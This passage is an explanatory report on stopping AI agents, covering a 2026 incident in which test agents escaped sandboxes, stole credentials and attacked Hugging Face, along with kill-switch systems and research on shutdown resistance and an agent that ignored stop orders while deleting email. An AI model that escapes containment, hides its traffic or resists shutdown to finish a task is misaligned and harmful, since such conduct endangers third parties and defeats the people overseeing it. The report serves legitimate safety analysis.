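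A fairer test would finalize the monitor's design first, then have a separate team create new harmful runs and mix them with many ordinary ones. The developer would report how many harmful runs the monitor caught, how early it caught them and how many harmless runs it flagged. The test should include the staff who receive the alarms, since OpenAI's on-call team received a genuine warning on 27 June and let the run continue.

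## How are running agents halted, and how fast?

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped the first runs five and a half hours after an alert, and took ten days to shut down the last known copy from the internal research model's family. In November, it announced a system that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. But the most damaging delays of 2026 came before anyone had decided to stop a model.

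### Ways to halt an agent

Developers can halt an agent narrowly, by blocking one command, or broadly, by withdrawing its model from all use. Broader halts prevent more harm but interrupt more legitimate work. After any kind of halt, some of what the agent started can remain.

| Halt | What it stops | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A single command | An agent still pursuing the same plan |
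| Pause the run | The agent's next steps, until someone resumes it | Programs the agent has already started |
| End the run | The agent, permanently | Notes, accounts and stored keys that other agents can use |
| Revoke credentials | Logins with the keys that staff know about | Other keys, and accounts the agent has created |
| Cut the network | Traffic between the sandbox and the outside | Code already running on outside machines |
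| Stop every run of one kind | All agents on a given test or task | The same model at work on other tasks |
| Withdraw the model | Every use of that model | Related models, and anything its agents installed or published |

Suppose the retailer's agent has written a script that resets 10,000 customers' passwords, one per second. If the retailer pauses the agent after a minute, the model issues no more commands, but the script runs for another two and three-quarter hours unless someone also stops the machine. The July attack left a similar problem on Hugging Face's servers, where agents had installed a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. Ending the runs at OpenAI would have cut off the commands but left the program in place.

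What agents leave behind can also undo an earlier halt. On 19 July, agents regained control of OpenAI's package store using key material and code that earlier agents had left there. They could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so revoking any one credential would not have kept them out.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It could not clean up everything itself, because agents had also used four accounts on four outside services. According to OpenAI, agents had used one as a relay and staging area and another to store data, and had only read data through the other two.

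### Where the time went in July

OpenAI's response stretched over 32 days, from the first alert about the hacking tests to the shutdown of the last copy.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reveals agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | – |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package store offline | 8 days |
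| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | 2 days |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 4 days to the start |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reports unusual requests involving identities and permissions | 6 days from the end of the attack |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 20 July | OpenAI has blocked all new ExploitGym launches | Less than 1 day and a half |
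| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it | 5 days |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, from the same family | 4 days |

Technical limits do not explain why eight days passed after the first alert, because responders already knew which test the agents came from. OpenAI does not say who could have overruled the on-call staff's advice. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests this authority was unclear.

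Stopping that run alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the attacking agents came from runs launched on or after 7 July. The decision to resume testing therefore mattered more. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and other agents reach the internet when they should not have. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know that the board existed or what the agents' communication meant. They closed the routes they knew about and let testing resume. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

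The cause of the delay on 19 July is harder to identify, because OpenAI does not say how much of the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped runs was spent investigating and how much was spent deciding. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a machine underlying the package store and created another administrator account. One agent captured the flag for its task three minutes before OpenAI began stopping the runs.

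After 20 July, finding every copy seems to have been the harder problem. Staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the model's family had stopped, but OpenAI found another checkpoint in light use six days later. Staff may have had the authority to shut it down but not known it was running.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

In August, OpenAI adopted two time limits. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

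Under the second limit, a run should pause unless staff can show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Had this limit applied on 19 July, responders who used the full hour would have paused the agents by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

An hour can still be too long. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after one of the company's servers first returned private files. Claude agents could also do a lot of damage in an hour. Mythos 5 averaged at least 55 actions an hour over its run, and Opus 4.7 needed only 45 actions to download every user's email address.

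OpenAI is building software to end evaluations when the people it pages don't respond quickly. It wants shutdown for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic. It is also developing a tool that can halt runs across the company by task, agent or type of test, so that responders don't have to find and stop each run separately.

In some settings, Anthropic already lets software halt an agent without waiting for a person. It built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks it before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses this system for its internal hacking tests and a modified version for higher-risk reinforcement learning. It also asks outside testers to end any run that goes beyond its scope.

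Anthropic has decided in advance what should end a run, which avoids a dispute over authority during an attack. But people learn of a halt only afterwards, so they cannot prevent a mistaken one. The classifier also offers no protection against attacks it fails to recognise.

### The run that did not stop in September

The new rules failed in one respect within weeks. In September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get around its internet restrictions and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

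The run then continued for about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that OpenAI had expected it to stop automatically, and when it did not, staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone eventually shut it down by hand. Detection and the start of human review took about 18 minutes of the roughly 168-minute delay. The failed automatic stop caused part of the rest, but a responder who knew that the 30-minute rule applied should still have paused the run about two hours earlier.

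The September response took less than three hours, while in July nearly 12 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first stopped runs. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the new procedures helped, because the September model seems to have gained only limited access and staff were watching for this kind of breach.

### Cutting off a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the stopping system the company announced in November. The system covers work in OpenAI's research infrastructure that uses a model's output, including training and evaluations. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's software requests an identification number from Control Room and must send it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.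 Once someone orders the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces no more output for it.

Control Room is designed to stop a job without relying on the job's own software or the model to follow a stop order. This matters because researchers' code varies and changes often, while all requests for output pass through a few common routes. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores recent permissions to handle a large volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

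If Control Room fails, OpenAI's research models produce no output, so an agent that disabled it would stop itself and all the others. Ordinary outages also halt research. If Control Room were unavailable 0.1% of the time, the models would produce no output for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order to stop. In September, the system would have replaced the automatic stop that failed, but it could not have ended the confusion over whether to order a stop. It also leaves the underlying job running without a model, so a script like the one resetting passwords could continue. CIOL found no independent tests of the system's speed, and OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the system.

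The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) states that OpenAI now stops work automatically when its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Under this later policy, the September run should have ended when monitoring flagged it, without a debate.

### Isolation and short-lived credentials buy time

Even a fast halt comes too late if an agent can do serious harm in its first minutes after escaping isolation. Multiple layers of isolation slow the escape and give monitors more chances to notice it. Suppose an agent needs ten hours to get through each layer and has an independent 20% chance of being halted each hour. It then has about an 11% chance of getting through one layer (0.8^10) and about a 0.1% chance of getting through three (0.8^30).

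The calculation assumes that each layer needs a separate attack. That assumption failed in July, when control of OpenAI's package store was enough to get agents around the network restriction on their sandboxes. Anthropic's weakness was simpler, because it had largely relied on the test environment being configured correctly.

OpenAI now runs high-risk work in virtual machines, which separate an agent's software from the computer underneath. It restricts network access both at the sandbox and around the whole group of machines, and it has added controls to stop an agent from changing those restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Anthropic asks outside testers to run hacking tests without live internet access by default, allowing a connection only to the model and keeping the keys for that connection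 outside the sandbox.

Credentials that expire quickly also limit the damage while people are still deciding. On 9 July, agents obtained year-long access tokens for the package store. One-hour tokens would have expired that evening, even though nobody at OpenAI had noticed the agents, but this would have helped only if the agents had been unable to get new ones. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the store used to approve tokens. They could then issue their own, so short lifetimes would have made little difference until OpenAI replaced the key.

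Giving each run its own credential makes it possible to cut off one run without interrupting others. Many of OpenAI's jobs shared one credential for the package store, so revoking it would have interrupted harmless work along with the attack. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs after the July outage.

### The cost of stopping by mistake

Pausing a harmless run usually loses much less work than ending it. Suppose a developer has 20,000 harmless runs that last 24 hours each, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. If the developer pauses each of those 200 runs for 30 minutes, it loses 100 hours of agents' work out of 480,000, or 0.02%. If it ends them halfway through instead, it loses 2,400 hours, or 0.5%.

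If each of the 200 false alarms instead paused all 20,000 runs for half an hour, the tests would stop for a total of 100 hours, about four times their planned length. A developer can therefore pause a single run on weak evidence, but needs stronger evidence to stop every run of the same kind. Evidence that agents are sharing credentials would be a good reason to stop them all, because any of the other agents might already have those credentials.

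Monitoring agents can cost more than halting them by mistake. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. At that figure, a developer trying to cut costs would save more by making monitoring cheaper than by accepting longer delays before a pause.

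Halting an agent during ordinary work can cause harm. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's database may leave customers unable to use either the old system or the new one. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent save its progress and by preparing a way to reverse each stage. Hacking tests rarely need these precautions, so they are a good place to start using automatic halts.

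### Pausing the training of new models

A developer that cannot tell whether its environments are safe may have to stop more than the runs where it noticed a problem. After July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models being prepared for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many jobs involving its Astra model or hacking research also remained paused. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

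Hugging Face was only one reason for that pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest level of concern for hacking ability. OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment work during the pause, and said the effort had caused significant costs and delays to its research.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of that training, but some environments were still paused pending human review or an updated classifier.

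After the September breach, OpenAI paused for a second time, stopping some training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models when they had access to tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors to get out of sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. Harder routes may still exist, so OpenAI still depends on detecting escapes and halting them.

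The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

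In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about the risks of an activity. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them a goal to work towards for AI and acknowledges that new abilities in AI models are hard to predict.

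Six weeks later, OpenAI announced Control Room and said that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. A good safety case could have prevented the restart on 7 July, because OpenAI would have had to explain why agents had taken over the package store and what would contain them if they found another flaw. But OpenAI judges its own evidence, and no outside body has to agree before training continues. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review those judgements, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

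## Will an agent accept being halted?

Even a halt enforced from outside depends on the agent leaving the mechanism alone. An agent with no wish to survive can still have a reason to interfere, because being halted would keep it from finishing its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent finishes its task 80% of the time if nobody stops it, and people stop one run in four. Its chance of finishing is then 60%. Disabling the halt would raise that to 80%, so an agent that values only the finished task gains by doing so.

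Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that agents may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Suppose an agent values finishing the task at 1 and defying a stop order at −2. On average, disabling the halt then gains 0.2 and loses 0.5 (0.25 × 2), so the agent leaves it in place. Whether an agent has a reason to resist therefore depends on what training has taught it to value, and researchers have proposed several ways to remove that reason.

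### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 7 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20). If the person knows which case applies, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 9 (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0). The robot gains 2 by leaving the switch alone because she has information it lacks.

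If *U* is the action's value to a person who always chooses correctly, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0)}

In the example, the gain is 2, the smaller of 9 and 2. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, but only if it treats the person's choice as evidence of which it is. If it treated her choice as a random event that ends half of all runs, waiting would be worth only 3.5, and it would do better to act.

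The gain from waiting disappears once the robot is certain of the action's value. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting both yield 10 when the person is certain to allow it, and any chance that the person will wrongly stop it makes waiting worse. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

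A more confident robot also tolerates less human error. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, which is better than acting as long as the person errs less than about 18% of the time. For a robot that is 99% sure its action is good, the limit is about 2%. But a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it is of little use, as Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*. A designer therefore has to make the robot uncertain enough to defer without making it useless. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people make mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

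The Claude incidents suggest that an agent's uncertainty may not last. Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate when a researcher challenged it. An agent that dismisses its doubts this way also loses its reason to let a person decide.

One reply is that a stop order should itself make the agent less confident because, as Thorstad argues, it is a credible sign that continuing could turn out badly. If a person mistakenly orders a stop in 10% of good cases and fails to order one in 10% of bad cases, a stop order raises the agent's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome from 10% to 50%, and the expected value of continuing falls from 7 to −5. But if the agent's initial estimate was 1%, the order raises it to only about 8%, and continuing still appears to be worth about 7.5. The reply works for an overconfident agent only if the agent believes that people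 rarely give such orders by mistake.

The game also assumes that the agent is trying to benefit the person. Training that awards a point for capturing a flag doesn't create that aim. An agent that cares only about the point has reason to treat a stop order as an obstacle, and learns nothing useful from it about the value of its task.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody tells it about them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing for that trip. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its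 designers still want the boxes from outside.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of a feature of its task. The agent then needs a learning rule that ignores the change. They compare two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both estimate the future reward from each action. After each step, the rules move their estimates towards these targets:

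| Rule | Target | Next action the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*) | The best one available |
| Sarsa | *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | The one the agent actually takes |

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, *a*′ is the next action taken, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. When it rains, the person forces the robot to take an action worth 0. Q-learning ignores the forced action and, without discounting, values going outside at 1. Sarsa averages the values of the forced and free actions and values going outside at 0.5, so the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in its update with one sampled from the robot's own policy.

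Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee covers only the long run. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, so the operator can't interrupt it every time from the start. The probability of interruption can, however, rise towards 1 as the agent learns. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. A learning agent therefore doesn't have to resist interruption just because it is highly intelligent.

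It is unclear how much this result helps with language models. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Much reinforcement learning for language models uses policy search, including the method that credits each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average.

Suppose five of ten training attempts trigger an automatic halt and score 0, while the other five finish and score 1. Each halted attempt gets a credit of −0.5 and each finished one gets +0.5. If the finished attempts broke the same rules but escaped the monitor, training favours escaping the monitor. Discarding the halted attempts may not solve the problem. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. Developers that halt runs automatically during training,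 as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, have to decide how those runs should count.

A language model can also read about a coming shutdown and plan around it, even if it has never experienced one. A learning rule that ignores past interruptions doesn't address that kind of planning. Safe interruptibility can help developers avoid accidentally teaching an agent to resist, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will accept a halt.

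### No preference about the length of a run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing an agent's preference for running longer. He starts from a theorem, explained by Thorstad, that under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers the outcome of continuing to run, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers the outcome of shutting down. An agent with no preference between the two outcomes has no reason to do either.

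*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore suggests training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The retailer's agent, for example, would prefer a 50-action run that found ten weaknesses to one that found nine, but it would have no preference between either of these and a run that someone stopped after ten actions.

Having no preference between a short run and a long one differs from being indifferent between them. An indifferent agent would have a reason to extend its run if the longer run revealed one extra weakness, whereas an agent with no preference would still have none, even with the extra weakness.

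Suppose the retailer's agent finds one weakness every five actions, and there is an even chance that someone will halt it after ten actions instead of letting it take all 50. It could spend its first action disabling the halt. An ordinary agent compares the expected number of weaknesses found, which is 6 if it leaves the halt alone and 9.8 if it disables the halt. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible length of the run.

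| Length of run | Leaves the halt alone | Disables the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50 actions | 10 | 9.8 |

Thornley's agent doesn't disable the halt, because doing so would waste one action however long the run lasts. He calls the principle behind this choice Timestep Dominance in *The Shutdown Problem*, an earlier statement of the proposal.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train such agents with a reward that falls when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent does best by choosing lengths at random and performing well whichever it chooses. Thorstad reports that agents trained this way came close to the best possible scores on both in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to lengthen the game.

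Thorstad objects that Thornley's agents give up too much. If a short game yields one coin and a long game two, an ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets two coins, while Thornley's agent chooses each length half the time and averages 1.5. If the long game yielded 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5, and the gap grows without limit as the long game's yield rises. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he would be richer for not paying. Both ignore how their choice affects which outcome they get.

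Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, because it compares an agent only with the best possible performance in a run of the same length. This difference matters more in long unattended work than where the developer decides how long a run lasts, as in a hacking test with a fixed budget. An agent that doesn't care when its run ends has little reason to repair a fault that is about to crash its machine, even when its user would want it to.

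None of the three proposals makes an agent careful about third parties. An agent could satisfy Thornley's condition and still break into a stranger's server before it is shut down.

### Palisade Research's shutdown experiments

The best-known test of whether language models resist shutdown comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues there gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models used a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model saw a notice that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems.

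When given no instruction about how to respond to a shutdown, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if the shutdown interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

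Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explained the behaviour, because the models had a task to finish and nothing told them plainly which order came first. When the researchers added to the strengthened instruction that the models could comply by asking for the next problem, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when the instructions said the reason for the shutdown was that the operators would wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more.

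This is good evidence against a survival drive in this experiment, but it doesn't make the original result harmless. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves as the theory predicts for any agent that values finishing its task. Clear instructions can outweigh that incentive, but operators have to foresee the conflict and write them in advance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, so their result doesn't show whether their wording would have worked on Grok 4, the model that resisted most when instructed to comply.

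Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing hurt nobody, and that the problem was largely limited to one of the thirteen models. The second point holds only when the user has told the models to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs.

Where many agents work together, some might resist the halting of another. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California experiments in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying the way humans protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If agents behave this way in real work, a developer that halts one agent may also have to stop others from interfering.

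### Stop requests and forged stop requests

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler question on newer models, whether an agent stops when someone tells it to. They cut off recordings of software work at chosen points, inserted a stop request and recorded the model's response. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. Two thirds of the tasks came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions.

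The harness named a trusted operator and let the agent check whether a request carried the operator's digital signature. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the agent delayed stopping, refused to stop or continued the task. With signatures available, non-compliance was most common on Terminal-Bench 2, at 3.6% of tests, followed by SWE-chat (1.4%) and SWE-bench Verified (0.8%).

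Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without signatures, so the request was unverified text. In a separate test, they planted a false stop request in files and query results that the agent read, where the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a planted request |
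|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, most models that readily obeyed genuine requests also obeyed forged ones. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored nearly all the forgeries but also nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. When it could check signatures, it obeyed every genuine request. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable doubt about who is giving the order. The last two columns are only roughly comparable, because the planted request used only the wording, out of six, that models obeyed most often when the request was genuine.

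Doubt does not explain every failure to stop, because some agents confirmed the signature and still went on. This happened in 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat. Agents often gave the unfinished task as their reason. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown but postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished fix. When it was told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, the same model wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Some failures look more like mistakes than resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers classified by reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

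An operator who watched only for refusals would miss most cases of non-compliance. In 385 of the 502 non-compliant responses without signatures, the agent simply carried on with the task.

GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack on Hugging Face, but when signatures were available, it failed to stop in at most 0.3% of tests in each of the three collections. A model that keeps going despite signs of harm may therefore still obey a clear, verified order to stop. Even so, if 700 agents each had an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring a stop message, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one carried on (1 − 0.997^700).

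Unlike in Palisade's experiment, the agents in these tests had no opportunity to tamper with the shutdown mechanism or prevent the request, so the improvement from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6 may reflect the easier test. The researchers also blocked the agents' commands and recorded only the immediate response, so the tests did not show whether a model that chose to stop would stay stopped. The tasks were ordinary software work, and the results may not hold for an agent in the middle of an attack. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Other models, acting as judges, rated how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations, and gave those from Terminal-Bench an average score of 0.975, compared with 0.788 for those from SWE-chat.

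### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting email after its user had told it to stop. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to her inbox. She had instructed it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved (Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the harness compressed the agent's transcript, and Yue says the agent lost the instruction in the process.

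Screenshots that Yue published show the agent issuing commands to delete old email in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. Yue wrote that she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The agent stopped only when she killed all its processes there, according to a message reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

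The public evidence is mainly Yue's posts and screenshots, which show the failed stop more clearly than the amount of damage. The AI-written incident summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

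The case also doesn't show that the model resisted being stopped. The screenshots don't show whether Yue's messages reached the model between commands or waited in a queue until it had finished. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they are right, the software may have treated her longer messages as ordinary conversation, and "stop" alone might have worked.

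### Stopping by message and stopping by force

A stop message is more text for the model to read. For it to work, the harness has to deliver it before the next harmful command, and the model has to treat it as an order from someone with authority and comply. If the harness later compresses the transcript, the summary has to include the order.

Yue stopped her agent by killing the processes on her computer, which did not require the agent's cooperation. Control Room, OpenAI's system for cutting off a model's output, works on the same principle. An agent cannot misread, dispute or forget such a halt, but it may be able to disable the mechanism if it can reach it. This is a practical concern, because in the July attack agents took over OpenAI's package store and read credentials for its security sensors. Developers therefore need to keep the halt mechanism, and the keys that control it, on systems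 that no agent can enter.

Unlike a forced halt, a stop message lets the agent leave its work in a safe state. Orseau and Armstrong say that agents need to do this when they know about an interruption in advance, and that it may require a completely different solution from theirs. An agent that is moving a company's database could use a minute's warning to finish copying a record or restore the old system. The developer can send a signed stop message, then cut off the agent a minute later whether or not it has replied. If the agent is attacking someone else's system, the developer should skip the warning, because a minute was long enough for Yue's agent to ignore one order and keep deleting.

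## What can the organisations that are hit do, and what must they be told?

An organisation under attack from someone else's agent can shut the agent out of its systems if it notices the attack, but it can't read the agent's instructions, send it a trusted stop message or cut off the model that runs it. Hugging Face shut out a group of agents on 13 July 2026, about two and a half days after they got in, and learned a week later that they were OpenAI's. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

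### How Hugging Face fought back

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found the intrusion through a language model that sorts alerts from its security tools. A group of related alerts exposed the break-in.

Hugging Face's later technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), is less favourable to the company. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of the company's defences produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their priority as it should have, and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the sorting worked but happened late. The attack also peaked on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

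The number of actions made the attack hard to follow. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay, counts 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, including some on other organisations' systems. On 11 July alone there were 7,677, or about one every 11 seconds. Most of them failed, which made the few that worked hard to find. Hugging Face grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. Reading them all at two minutes per cluster would take one person about 209 hours.

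Hugging Face therefore gave the logs to its own AI agents, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It could run this model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

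The analysis mattered because a company can only replace the credentials it knows an attacker has taken. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. This is reasonable for an AI company with its own hardware, but a small business may not be able to afford to do it. Developers could help by verifying incident responders in advance and giving them access to models with fewer restrictions.

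The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to the police. It found that the agents had read five customer datasets, apparently related to hacking benchmarks, and some records of search queries. It found no tampering with public models or datasets.

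Most of the weaknesses exploited in the attack on Hugging Face were ordinary, and organisations can fix such weaknesses without knowing whether their next attacker will be a person or an agent. In passages quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company lists overly broad access and long-lived credentials among them, and says a capable human could have exploited the same flaws. One stolen credential worked on several clusters because the account behind it had too much access.

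### What the victim could not see

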